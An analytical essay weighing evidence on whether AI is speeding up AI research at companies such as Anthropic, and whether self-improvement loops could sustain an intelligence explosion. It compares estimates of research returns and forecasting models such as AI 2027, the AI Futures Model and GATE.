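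Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on the day of publication that he agreed with much of what METR concluded. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement, in which he accepted that AI was accelerating the company's research but said the size of the effect was hard to determine. He said Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis of its pace of progress in the coming weeks. The company had been more cautious in public that summer, and METR judged that Anthropic's August risk report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

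### Signs of acceleration outside the companies

If AI research has sped up, public measures of AI should eventually show it. Epoch AI tested four such measures for a change of pace since 2023. It found strong evidence of acceleration in its own capabilities index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index it built from several mathematics benchmarks, but not in the fourth measure.

Epoch AI got the best fit to those three measures from two straight lines rather than a single curve that bends upwards. One line covers reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and the other covers all other models. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves also fitted each individual measure well, so Epoch AI can't give a precise growth rate.

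This is good evidence that progress sped up but poor evidence that AI caused it, because a new training method can produce a steeper line even if people did all the research behind it. A feedback loop should make the pace keep rising as AI takes on more of the work, whereas one new method could raise it only once. Two straight lines look more like the effect of a new method, although a few years of data can't rule out a feedback loop.

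The same finding complicates METR's comparison. Its earlier period begins in March 2024, before any company had released a reasoning model, and ends in October 2025, when they were common. If Anthropic's reasoning models also improve faster than its older models did, part of the difference between the two periods comes from the switch to reasoning models. METR's estimate that AI caused most of the acceleration by October 2026 has to account for this switch as well as for hiring.

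Benchmarks also can't show whether models are producing anything new. In *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*, which METR published in August 2026, Cunningham and Rush use public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to examine whether language models have raised the rate of discovery. A count of discoveries has no maximum score, and a developer can't improve it by training a model on the test. But discoveries differ greatly in importance, and a burst of them may only mean that AI has quickly worked through a backlog of problems that people could have solved but hadn't found the time to try.

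Of those three fields, algorithms matter most for recursive self-improvement, because better algorithms can make the next model cheaper to train. But public records don't include what companies keep private. Anthropic held back METR's evidence about what is driving its speed-up, partly to keep competitors from using it. The discoveries that contribute most to the feedback loop may therefore be the last to appear in any public count.

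## Do research gains outpace the growing difficulty of new ideas?

After doubling at one company, the pace of progress could fade, hold steady or keep rising. In the growth model built on Jones's equation, progress keeps accelerating after AI takes over the research only if the returns ratio r is above 1.

Researchers estimate r by taking a past period in which research effort and efficiency both grew and dividing the number of times efficiency doubled by the number of times effort doubled. Cunningham and colleagues show that this gives r exactly only if efficiency grew at a constant rate. If hiring has recently sped up and progress hasn't caught up yet, the estimate is too low.

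### Counting research effort

Suppose a company's algorithms become 16 times as efficient over four years (four doublings) while its research staff grows from 100 to 800 people (three doublings). Dividing four by three gives an r of 1.33, which is above the threshold of 1.

The answer changes if effort is measured by something other than staff. Suppose that over those years pay per researcher doubled, the price of computation fell by three-quarters, and the company always split its research budget evenly between researchers and computation. Spending on each then rose 16-fold, which bought 8 times as many researchers and 64 times as much computation.

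| Effort counted in | Growth over four years | Doublings | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 8-fold | 3 | 1.33 |
| Dollars | 16-fold | 4 | 1.00 |
| Researchers and computation, weighted by spending | 23-fold | 4.5 | 0.89 |
| Computation | 64-fold | 6 | 0.67 |

The company made the same discoveries in every row. Cunningham and colleagues weight inputs by spending, reasoning that a company minimizing its costs will spend most on the inputs that contribute most. Counting only staff attributes to people discoveries that also required more chips. The stock of chips stays fixed in a software intelligence explosion, so a value of r based on staff alone is probably too high for that case.

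Estimates of r from real data also depend heavily on how research effort is measured. Tadepalli puts the growth of algorithmic efficiency at about 2.5-fold a year and staff growth at the leading companies at about 2.4-fold, which gives his r of 1.07. If computation for experiments also counts as effort, effort grows about 3.2-fold a year and r drops to 0.80. Research and engineering staff across the sector grew by only about 23% a year, and using that rate instead would give an r of 4.4. The sector-wide count has some merit because companies read one another's papers and hire one another's staff, but it includes many people who do nothing to improve the leading models.

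### What the estimates say

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues examined research in traditional industries. Cunningham and colleagues cite the paper for the finding that steady progress in fields from agriculture to semiconductors has needed ever more research effort.

This doesn't show that r is below 1, though people often take it as evidence against an intelligence explosion. Thorstad cites chip-industry figures against Bostrom in which about four doublings of research effort produced about 21 doublings of the transistor count, an r of roughly 5. People did the research, and their number didn't grow in step with the chips' performance, so chips did not improve explosively.

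The value for transistors may be irrelevant to software. The table lists the published estimates for software that Tadepalli collected, plus the value that Cunningham and colleagues use. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) gives the estimate for computer chess. Two other estimates come from Forethought reports, one by Eth and Davidson and one by Davidson and Houlden, and two more come from a 2025 Epoch AI article by Ho and Whitfill.

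| Estimate | Field | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of software | none given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
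| Cunningham and colleagues | Language models | about 1 | none given |

Davidson and Houlden based their central value on computer vision, which seems a better guide than chess. Vision systems are neural networks that researchers improve by training and testing, much as they do language models, whereas chess programs long depended on hand-written search rules.

Most of the central values are a little above 1, which slightly favours acceleration, but only Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models has a range entirely above 1. The seven estimates are also not all independent. Tadepalli's estimate and the one by Cunningham and colleagues both rely on the same 2024 study of how fast the compute needed to train language models to a given performance fell.

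Tadepalli's growth rates also come from different periods. Three of his four sources on efficiency cover roughly the decade from 2012, but his staff figures begin in late 2022, when ChatGPT set off a hiring boom. If staff grew more slowly before then, he is dividing by too high a growth rate, and the true r is higher than his estimate. Nobody knows whether the returns estimated for chess and vision carry over to language models.

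### Why efficiency is so hard to measure

Researchers do not observe algorithmic efficiency directly. They usually estimate how much extra training compute alone should have improved models, then attribute the rest of the improvement to algorithms. Any error in the compute figures therefore carries over into the efficiency estimate, and Cunningham and colleagues note that compute estimates for models released since 2024 are uncertain.

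In the best-known estimate, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, Ho and colleagues (2024) found that developers needed half as much compute every 8.4 months to train a model that performs equally well. Their 95% interval for this halving time runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months. A similar study of image recognition found a halving time of nine months. Both studies cover only training compute. Whitfill and colleagues (2025) put progress across the whole development process at 3.5-fold a year, while Ho, writing for Epoch AI in February 2026, put it at tenfold a year.

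Tadepalli's efficiency return depends instead on the cost of running a finished model. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) estimates how fast that cost has fallen, using the prices of openly available models that reach a given score on a test of graduate-level science questions. After removing the effect of better hardware, it finds that the cost fell 3.2-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.75. Raw prices fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. Part of that drop came from companies using more compute in training so that smaller, cheaper models could do the same work. When chips are scarce, that extra training leaves less compute for other uses.

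*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) raises a more serious problem, which is that most of the gain in efficiency came from changes whose benefit depends on the size of the training run. Gundlach and colleagues retrained older model designs with and without particular innovations, then extrapolated the results to the size of the largest models. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. The size-dependent changes supplied a factor of 2,700, while changes that helped equally at every size supplied a factor of only about 2.6.

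Here is what each figure would mean for r if staff grew 2.4-fold a year.

| What the estimate covers | Efficiency gain per year | r |
|---|---|---|
| Gains that help equally at every size | 1.1-fold | 0.1 |
| Training image-recognition models | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
| Training language models | 2.7-fold | 1.15 |
| Running language models | 3.2-fold | 1.36 |
| The whole process, Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5-fold | 1.5 |
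| The whole process, Ho | 10-fold | 2.7 |

Tadepalli gives the cost of running language models half the weight in his average and splits the other half equally among the first three rows. Without the first row, his r would rise from 1.07 to 1.26. A software intelligence explosion never occurs in the fifth of his simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, but occurs in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

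Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme formula to show why gains that depend on size matter so much. Suppose capability equals training compute multiplied by either compute or algorithm quality, whichever is smaller. If both double from 10 to 20, capability rises from 100 to 400. The usual method divides capability by compute, which gives 10 before and 20 after, so algorithms appear to have become twice as efficient. But doubling algorithm quality alone would have left capability at 100. An r measured while compute was growing could therefore reflect only gains that a company with a fixed stock of chips would never get.

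They also caution against treating the lowest figure, 0.1, as a forecast. Companies may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they were planning ever larger runs. If compute were fixed, companies would look for different algorithms, as university laboratories with small budgets already do to some extent. No leading company has had to do this, so it is unknown how well the search would go.

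### Does today's loop sustain itself?

Estimates of r apply to a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues also consider the present mixture of people and AI. They describe a loop in which research effort produces better algorithms, which produce more capable models, which add to research effort. The loop sustains itself if the strengths of these three links multiply to more than 1.

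In terms of doublings, the calculation goes as follows:

1. **Effort to efficiency.** Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled every year, and so has research effort. One doubling of effort therefore buys one doubling of efficiency.
2. **Efficiency to capability.** Models trained with twice as much compute score about 4.5 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling efficiency is worth the same 4.5 points.
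3. **Capability to effort.** To close the loop, those 4.5 points must double research effort. That requires about 15% more effort for each point.
4. **Comparison with the record.** Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. In spring 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that AI had multiplied their output by 4. Two doublings in 16 points is one doubling per 8 points, or about 9% per point.

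For the loop to sustain itself, effort would have to double every 4.5 points. It has been doubling every 8, so the loop would have to be about 1.8 times as strong. At its present strength, it amplifies progress from other sources. If a company doubled its algorithmic efficiency by hiring more people, the loop would add another 0.56 of a doubling, then 0.32, then 0.18, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 doublings including the first.

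The third link, how much a more capable model adds to research effort, is the most important input, and Cunningham and colleagues say they have almost no evidence for it. They consider the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate, and point out that people's work is only part of research, so quadrupling it doesn't quadruple the total. The calculation also attributes all of the staff's gain from AI to better models, although some of it came from companies running more AI.

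The 9% could also be too low for recent models, because it is an average over more than a year and the latest points may have been worth much more than the early ones. If the first 8 points multiplied effort by about 1.2 and the last 8 by about 3.4, the average would be the same but the loop would already be at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the return is rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. They also cite an Anthropic comparison of research decisions, in which Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025.

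Older studies offer a second way to estimate the link. They imply that one more point on the index is worth about as much as running 16% to 35% more copies of the same AI. How much this adds to total effort depends on the share of the research budget that goes on running AI. If the figure is 35%, that share would have to be just over half to reach the threshold, and if it is 16%, even the whole budget wouldn't be enough. No company publishes its share. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that internal coding agents' share of its research compute had grown 100-fold in six months, but that could mean growth from 0.2% to 20%, for example, which is still well short of half.

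The basic calculation also leaves out a second loop, in which AI can make AI cheaper to run, so that the same chips supply more AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues show that this loop could push the total above 1 even when the main loop alone is below 1. But they think it is weak at present, because of a METR experiment on NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as quickly as possible. People needed about $2,500 worth of labour for each 1% of extra speed. An AI agent found its first improvements for less, but made little further progress after a few thousand dollars. Running more copies of an agent that stops making progress this soon adds little, although the agent's results come from a single run.

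The first link could also change the conclusion. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, as Ho estimates, instead of threefold, one doubling of effort would produce about 2.1 doublings of efficiency, and the loop would be at 1.2 with the other inputs unchanged. But tenfold growth is hard to reconcile with those other inputs. Combined with threefold yearly growth in compute, it predicts that the index should rise by about 22 points a year, yet Claude gained only 16 points between two models released more than a year apart. Threefold growth in both predicts about 14 points a year, which is much closer to Claude's gain.

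### "Roughly 5–10× stronger"

Ramez Naam, a technology writer and novelist, reaches a more sceptical conclusion in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). He expects AI to improve very quickly by the standards of other technologies, but he writes that, on the best current data, the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away.

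Naam says his chart of the loop's strength is based on the model in the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, so his figure can be translated into their terms. If the first two links stay the same and the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak, research effort doubles only once every 23 to 45 points, instead of every 4.5. Over the 16 points between the two Claude models, it would have grown by a factor of only 1.3 to 1.6, not 4.

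The same calculation can use several published estimates of uplift. Kwa estimated an uplift of about 2.5, based on the amount of code that Anthropic produces. In METR's (2026) survey of technical workers, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, so the multiplier grew by a factor of about 1.5. The last column of the table assumes that labour makes up 55% of research effort, the weight in the rule of thumb that Kwa borrowed from Greenblatt.

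| Increase in people's output over 16 points | Points per doubling | Times stronger the loop must be | The same, if labour is 55% of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold (Anthropic staff) | 8 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 2.5-fold (Kwa) | 12 | 2.7 | 4.9 |
| 1.5-fold (METR's survey) | 26 | 5.7 | 10 |

Naam's range matches the bottom row, and Cunningham and colleagues' result is the top row before any adjustment for labour. With the same model, the conclusion can therefore change from "nearly strong enough" to "ten times too weak" depending only on which survey is used and how much weight labour is given.

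The adjustment for labour seems right, because AI research takes more than typing and thinking. METR's survey is a poor guide to the leading companies, however, because most technical workers don't have Anthropic's unreleased models or its budget for running them. The people it did cover may still have overestimated their gains. METR's staff, who knew about earlier gaps between perceived and real gains, reported the smallest increases of any group. The most reasonable reading of these numbers seems to be that Anthropic's loop was three to five times too weak in the spring of 2026.

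Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises Naam's other arguments and the replies to them. Naam holds that AI automates only short pieces of the research process, that each gain in capability speeds up research by less than the one before, and that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more money and chips. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas partly support him. They fitted an economic model to AI research and concluded that new ideas in the field are probably getting harder to find. As with transistors, this makes an explosion less likely but doesn't settle whether r is above 1.

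The blogger and economist Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay, called himself agnostic and said the case necessarily rests on many assumptions. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel disputes its main premise, that the loop will keep strengthening gradually. He compares AI research with mathematics, where models went from unreliable sums with four-digit numbers in 2023 to, by his account, solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in 88 hours. If research ability arrives as suddenly, a return measured in 2025 and early 2026 is of little use for predicting 2027. The comparison is strongest for the parts of AI research that take little compute to test, because testing a new training method requires a training run, whereas a proof can be checked line by line.

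### What METR's November figures change

METR's assessment of Anthropic came out after both calculations, and neither seems to have changed in response. Whitfill and Cunningham introduced their paper in July on METR's *Notes* page, which has no follow-up to it in the entries up to 16 November. Noahpinion mentions no new figure for the loop, though it does mention a second essay by Naam, which argues that swarms of AI agents are less effective than many people believe.

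Anthropic's index scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025, and METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the reason, so the finding bears directly on algorithmic efficiency. If compute and efficiency each supplied half of the earlier growth, compute still supplies 0.5 times the old pace and efficiency must supply the other 1.4. Efficiency would then be growing 2.8 times as fast as before. This alone doesn't raise r, because r compares growth in efficiency with growth in research effort, and effort at Anthropic also rose through hiring and AI.

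METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration allows a rough check on the third link. By the same arithmetic, AI would have made algorithmic progress about twice as fast as it would have been without AI. If doubling the pace takes twice the effort, AI has doubled the effort once over at least 16 points, and the loop is still about 3.6 times too weak. If researchers duplicate one another's work, so that doubling the pace takes about three times the effort, the loop is closer to two times too weak. AI could therefore have doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic even if the loop cannot sustain itself.

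The figures do count against one of Naam's supporting arguments, that AI progress shows no sign of acceleration. Noahpinion is cautious about them because outsiders can't check the data. thezvi points out that METR also observed no "strong diminishing returns". If that held up, new ideas at Anthropic would be getting harder to find only slowly, which would favour a higher r. But one year is a short time in which to detect diminishing returns.

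The October staff polls give the highest value. A twelvefold uplift is 3.6 doublings, which over a gain of 16 points would put the loop almost exactly at the threshold. But the staff were rating an internal model that presumably scores well above Opus 4.8. If the gain were 24 points, effort would double every 6.7 points, which is short of the threshold even before adjusting for the share of labour.

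Those polls can also be used to test the most recent returns, which the long averages hide. The reported uplift had doubled in a few months. To meet the threshold, it would have to double while the index rose by no more than 4.5 points. At 1.9 times a pace of 14 points a year, the index gains 4.5 points in about two months, so a doubling that took longer would not meet the threshold. However, the margin is small, and the uplift figures come from emoji votes.

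## Where can a reader inspect the premises?

A handful of inputs determine whether today's self-improvement loop looks nearly strong enough or ten times too weak, and some sources make those inputs much easier to find than others. When a source numbers its premises or writes them as equations, readers can identify which ones they disagree with. If it also gives values, readers can try different ones, and if its data are open, they can check where the values came from.

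| Source | Conclusion | Premises numbered or in equations? | Values given? | Data and code | What a reader must take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | An ultraintelligent machine would set off an explosion | No, a few sentences of prose | No | None | Several premises he left out |
| Chalmers | Human-level AI leads to superintelligence, absent defeaters | Yes, numbered | Only as examples | None needed | The proportionality thesis |
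| Yudkowsky | Returns on reinvested thinking could allow a rapid takeoff | Mostly prose | None for AI research | Published historical cases | How he weighs the cases |
| Schmidhuber | A Gödel machine makes only optimal rewrites | Yes, axioms and a theorem | Not applicable | None needed | That the axioms are true and useful proofs turn up |
| Davidson, Halperin and colleagues | Several feedback loops can together offset diminishing returns | Yes, equations | Yes, mostly from earlier studies | A reader can rework the equations | That past returns hold when AI does the research |
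| Ord | Infinite capability needs short enough rounds and large enough gains | Yes, equations | Only as examples | None needed | That generation times have a minimum |
| Whitfill and Wu | Chips for experiments may or may not be a bottleneck | Yes, equations | Yes, 2.58 or about zero | Estimates from public information | That research compute tracks training compute |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Today's loop probably amplifies progress without sustaining it | Yes, equations | Yes, for each link | Mostly public; key company figures missing | What Anthropic's staff say about their own output |
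| Anthropic, June 2026 | Claude is speeding up Anthropic's research | No | Yes, for code and test results | Internal | The counts, and what they leave out |
| METR, November 2026 | Anthropic's models improve about twice as fast, mostly because of AI | No | Yes, with ranges | Mostly redacted | METR's reading of the hidden evidence |

Readers can check the proofs in the Chalmers, Schmidhuber and Ord rows by hand, but the proofs don't establish how large the returns on AI research are. Anthropic can measure some of those returns but publishes little of what it measures. Its June chart shows code per engineer staying flat from 2021 to 2024, rising in 2025, when Claude began to run code as well as suggest it, and rising faster in 2026. That timing is consistent with the claim that Claude caused the rise, but outsiders can't see which teams wrote the extra code or how much of it was needed.

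The paper by Cunningham and colleagues is the best place to start for a reader who wants to dispute a particular number, because it gives a value for each link in their loop.

### AI 2027's takeoff model

Some forecasts also let readers change the inputs and rerun the calculation. The best known accompanies *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the scenario, a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and superintelligence by the end of that year. A superhuman coder is an AI that does the programming in AI research far faster and more cheaply than a company's best engineers.

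One model estimates when the superhuman coder arrives. A separate takeoff model estimates how long the rest takes:

1. It divides the path into three steps: from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher, from there to a superintelligent AI researcher, and from there to superintelligence in every field.
2. For each step, the forecasters estimate how many years human researchers would need without AI's help or extra chips.
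3. For each milestone, they estimate a progress multiplier, the factor by which AI speeds up algorithmic progress as a whole. This is research acceleration, not uplift.
4. The model divides the human years by the multiplier as it climbs.

The forecasters draw their inputs from wide ranges. The table uses central values, with the multiplier rising smoothly within each step. Its last column shows the results if the multiplier stops rising at 25.

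| Step | Years for humans alone | Progress multiplier | Time needed | Time if the multiplier stops at 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To superhuman AI researcher | 4 | 5 to 25 | 4.8 months | 4.8 months |
| To superintelligent AI researcher | 19 | 25 to 250 | 3.6 months | 9 months |
| To superintelligence | 95 | 250 to 2,000 | 1.9 months | 46 months |
| Total | 118 | | about 10 months | about 5 years |

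If the multiplier never rose above 5, the same work would take almost 24 years instead of ten months. Doubling all the human-only estimates would only extend it to about twenty months. A sceptic therefore has most reason to check the multipliers.

The forecasters chose the multipliers by judgement. From one step to the next, the human time grows about fivefold while the multiplier grows eightfold or tenfold, so the acceleration is already in the inputs. As with λ and β in Jones's equation, the result depends on the relative size of two quantities, but here the forecasters set the values that decide it. Their estimates may be right, but the ten-month result isn't separate evidence that progress would accelerate.

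Anyone who thinks experiments are a bottleneck has a reason to lower the last two multipliers. Even with an elasticity of 0.9 between thinking and experiments, extra labour alone couldn't reach 2,000 with a fixed supply of chips. AI would also have to learn much more from each experiment.

### titotal's critique and the reply

The most detailed criticism of these forecasts is *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (June 2025), by a physicist who writes under the name titotal. It examines the other model, which forecasts when a superhuman coder will arrive.

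One version of that model extrapolates the growth of METR's time horizon until it is long enough for a superhuman coder. In a large share of the simulations, growth is hyperbolic, with each doubling of the horizon taking 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting length.

The table assumes that a superhuman coder needs a horizon of ten working years, or 20,000 hours, and shows how long it takes to reach that horizon from two very different starting points.

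| | Starting at 15 minutes | Starting at 15 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Every doubling takes 4.5 months | 73 months | 100 months |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time | 37 months | 41 months |

If doubling times shrink, making today's AI sixty times worse delays the predicted superhuman coder by only four months. titotal complained that the assumed curve largely fixes the answer, so the measurements hardly matter. He also argued that the curve fitted METR's past data poorly, that other curves fitted the same few points but gave very different dates, and that a graph the team had circulated didn't come from the model.

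In a detailed reply, Lifland accepted several of the technical criticisms, and the team corrected its write-up. He gave two conceptual arguments for assuming that each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last. First, someone who can already carry out a one-year project needs few new skills for a two-year project, whereas moving from one hour to two may take more. Second, an AI that can do tasks of any length would have an infinite horizon, which plain exponential growth never reaches. He thought a rough model combined with judgement was still better than judgement alone.

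titotal seems right that the curve needed much better support, given how much of the result it determines. Lifland's conceptual argument makes faster doublings plausible, but it gives no reason for 10% instead of 2%, and at 2% infinity would be almost 19 years away instead of under four. The dispute is also a good advertisement for open models. titotal could find these problems because the team had published its code.

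### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced both models with a single one, the AI Futures Model. It has an interactive website where readers can set the inputs themselves. The loop runs as follows:

1. Training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency gives effective compute.
2. More effective compute gives AI a longer time horizon, and a longer horizon lets it do more of the coding.
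3. Coding labour and chips together determine how many experiments a company can run.
4. Research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and drawing the right lessons from them, determines how much each experiment is worth.
5. The results raise algorithmic efficiency, and further gains get harder to find.

Before AI takes over the coding, the most influential inputs include the horizon that a fully automated coder needs and whether each doubling is faster than the last. A horizon of 16 hours that doubles every four months reaches one working year in about 28 months and a hundred working years in about 54. A reader's opinion about the required horizon can therefore move the date by more than two years, and nobody has measured the right value.

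Once AI does all the coding, chips limit the number of experiments, and research taste matters most. Suppose that each doubling of efficiency makes the experiments for the next doubling 1.3 times as valuable, but the next doubling needs 1.5 times as much progress from them. On a fixed stock of chips, each doubling then takes about 15% longer than the last. If the experiments become 1.6 times as valuable instead, each doubling takes about 6% less time. These numbers are invented, but the AI Futures Model includes the same two effects and lets readers set both, while the earlier takeoff model offered only a multiplier. Tadepalli's model leaves out improvements in research taste, so readers who think AI research taste matters will find the AI Futures Model a fairer test.

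The new model's forecast for fully automated coding was several years later than the old one's, mainly because its builders now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. By November 2026 Kokotajlo had moved back towards the original date. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him as writing that "it seems like the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all". The quotation gives a date but not the inputs behind it. To test it, a reader would have to find model settings that produce 2027 and check whether the evidence supports them.

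In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam challenges one of those inputs, arguing that METR's tests favour clear-cut tasks that a computer can mark, while work inside companies is messier. From June to October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's systems could complete 80% of the time in the company's own research grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's chart would predict.

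Naam's evidence suggests that AI's horizon is not only shorter on real work than on tests but also grows more slowly. This is a serious objection because slower growth delays every later date in a forecast, with longer delays for more distant dates. If the horizon were only shorter, a modeller could allow for that by requiring a longer test horizon. However, the evidence covers only a few months and includes little or no data from Anthropic, because he finds that the company has released less detail than OpenAI and Google.

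### GATE

Epoch AI's GATE (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2025) is a model of the whole economy that readers can adjust online. In the model, investors pay for chips and research, which raise effective compute. More effective compute automates more tasks, which raises output, and investors spend part of that output on more chips and research.

GATE's most important input is the effective compute needed to automate every task. If chips and algorithms each contribute threefold growth a year, effective compute grows ninefold a year, and raising the requirement a thousandfold delays full automation by a little over three years. Another input is how easily automated tasks can substitute for the rest. If they are poor substitutes, the economy gains little until AI can do nearly everything. A third is the cost of expanding investment quickly. Higher costs delay automation even if the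 technology is just as promising.

The simulated investors in GATE also act on what they expect to happen. If a user changes the settings so that full automation is close, they invest more now, which brings it closer. With the default settings, they invest far more in AI than real companies do. Real investors might be too cautious, or GATE might give its investors too much knowledge of the future. Epoch AI recommends using GATE to explore how its parts interact, not as a literal forecast.

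The feedback in GATE runs mainly through investment and hardware. The AI Futures Model and Tadepalli's simulations are better suited to studying whether software improvements alone could sustain acceleration on a fixed supply of chips.

### Expert warnings

People who know AI research well have also reached conclusions that a reader can't reproduce. The most prominent example is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a September 2026 paper by Chan, Winter and 20 others. Its signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Microsoft's chief scientific officer and a co-founder of Anthropic, according to Olson (2026) in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*. They estimate that once AI does research as well as human experts, one developer could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers. In one of their scenarios, a year of advances takes weeks.

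The paper calls an explosion far from certain, as Olson notes, and argues mainly for preparation. If an explosion would leave governments very little time to act, reporting rules, independent evaluators and ways to pause the work have to exist beforehand. This argument requires only a realistic chance of an explosion, so it doesn't depend on knowing whether r is above 1. Readers who cite the paper as proof that an explosion is coming overstate its claim. The workforce of millions also counts only labour, and whether so many researchers would help depends on the disputed elasticity of substitution between thinking and experiments.

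Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a stronger claim in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, also from September 2026. According to ETV Bharat, he wrote that recursive self-improvement had been the main driver of AI's advances and defined it as "AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI". This loose definition requires neither autonomy nor runaway growth.

Amodei's claim that AI is the main driver goes further than METR's central estimates if he meant progress as a whole. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI is the main driver of the acceleration but accounts for only about 40% of the present pace. Amodei sees data that the public doesn't, so he may have good grounds for the claim about overall progress, but he hasn't given readers a way to check it.

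His motives don't show whether the claim is true either. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when he called for the industry to slow down. A chief executive might say this because he is frightened, because a slowdown would help a company that is ahead, or because a product that improves itself sounds valuable.

### What 25 researchers think

In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each and reported the results in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies and nine were academics. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than the company researchers.

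We can't infer from this sample what AI researchers in general believe. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and about one in seven agreed to take part. People who already found the subject important were probably more likely to accept. Ten of the 25 participants came through recommendations or through contacts in a training programme for AI safety researchers. Seven others had published on automated research or on intelligence explosions.

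The interviewers also gave participants a definition of an intelligence explosion that included exponential growth and a point after which the process no longer needs people. Exponential growth can be slow, so two people could accept this definition and expect very different futures.

Small differences in counting also change the headline figures. According to the summary, 17 of 25 participants expected companies or governments to reserve advanced research systems increasingly for themselves. In the detailed results, 20 people gave a clear answer on whether companies would release such models. Half expected the models to stay internal, a fifth expected public release, and the rest thought it would vary. These may be answers to slightly different questions. The researchers had Claude sort the transcripts into categories for results like these, which gives readers another step to check.

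Interviews are more useful for collecting reasons than for measuring how common a view is. Twelve participants said that releasing a strong research model would help competitors, and ten said that serving customers would use up chips needed for research. On the other side, ten said that companies need revenue and can't afford to hold back their best products. A reader can test these reasons against what companies do later. By October 2026 Anthropic had several unreleased models that outsiders knew about mainly through METR, which fits the reasons for withholding models, but it had also kept releasing new ones.

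The gap between company researchers and academics is harder to interpret. Company researchers see unpublished results, which is a reason to trust them more. But they also chose to work on this technology, and their careers, and often the value of their shares, depend on it. Interviews can't show whether the two groups differ because company researchers know more or because people who already held those views were more likely to join the companies.

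### What Anthropic removed from METR's assessment

METR tried to rely on more than testimony in its assessment, but Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

ETV Bharat reproduces METR's statement that its full report ran to about 100 pages before the redactions. According to thezvi, the redacted parts include the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers can see METR's conclusion that nothing seems likely to stop progress within a year but not the reasoning behind it. thezvi also quotes METR as saying that its interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics and that Anthropic withheld some relevant information from METR.

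Anthropic wanted the redactions partly to avoid helping competitors. Sam McCandlish argued that a road map for going faster would also worsen the risks METR was studying. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check and called the decision a tradeoff.

The road-map argument is convincing for methods, because publishing a much better way to train models, if Anthropic has found one, would help everyone train stronger ones. It is less convincing for totals. A rival who learned that algorithmic efficiency grew fourfold in a year, for example, would know that large gains are possible but not how to make them, and outsiders could still learn a great deal about r from that figure. Some redactions presumably covered more revealing things, and METR says a few are hard even to describe without giving away what Anthropic asked it to hide. METR published a table of the important evidence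 it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know roughly where the gaps are.

As a result, METR says, "the public must rely on our judgment more than we consider ideal". This matters more than it would for a simple measurement, because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR says that neither its own staff nor Anthropic's researchers were sure how to fit it together. Someone with the full report might reasonably reach a different conclusion, but readers of the public version can mostly decide only how far to trust METR.

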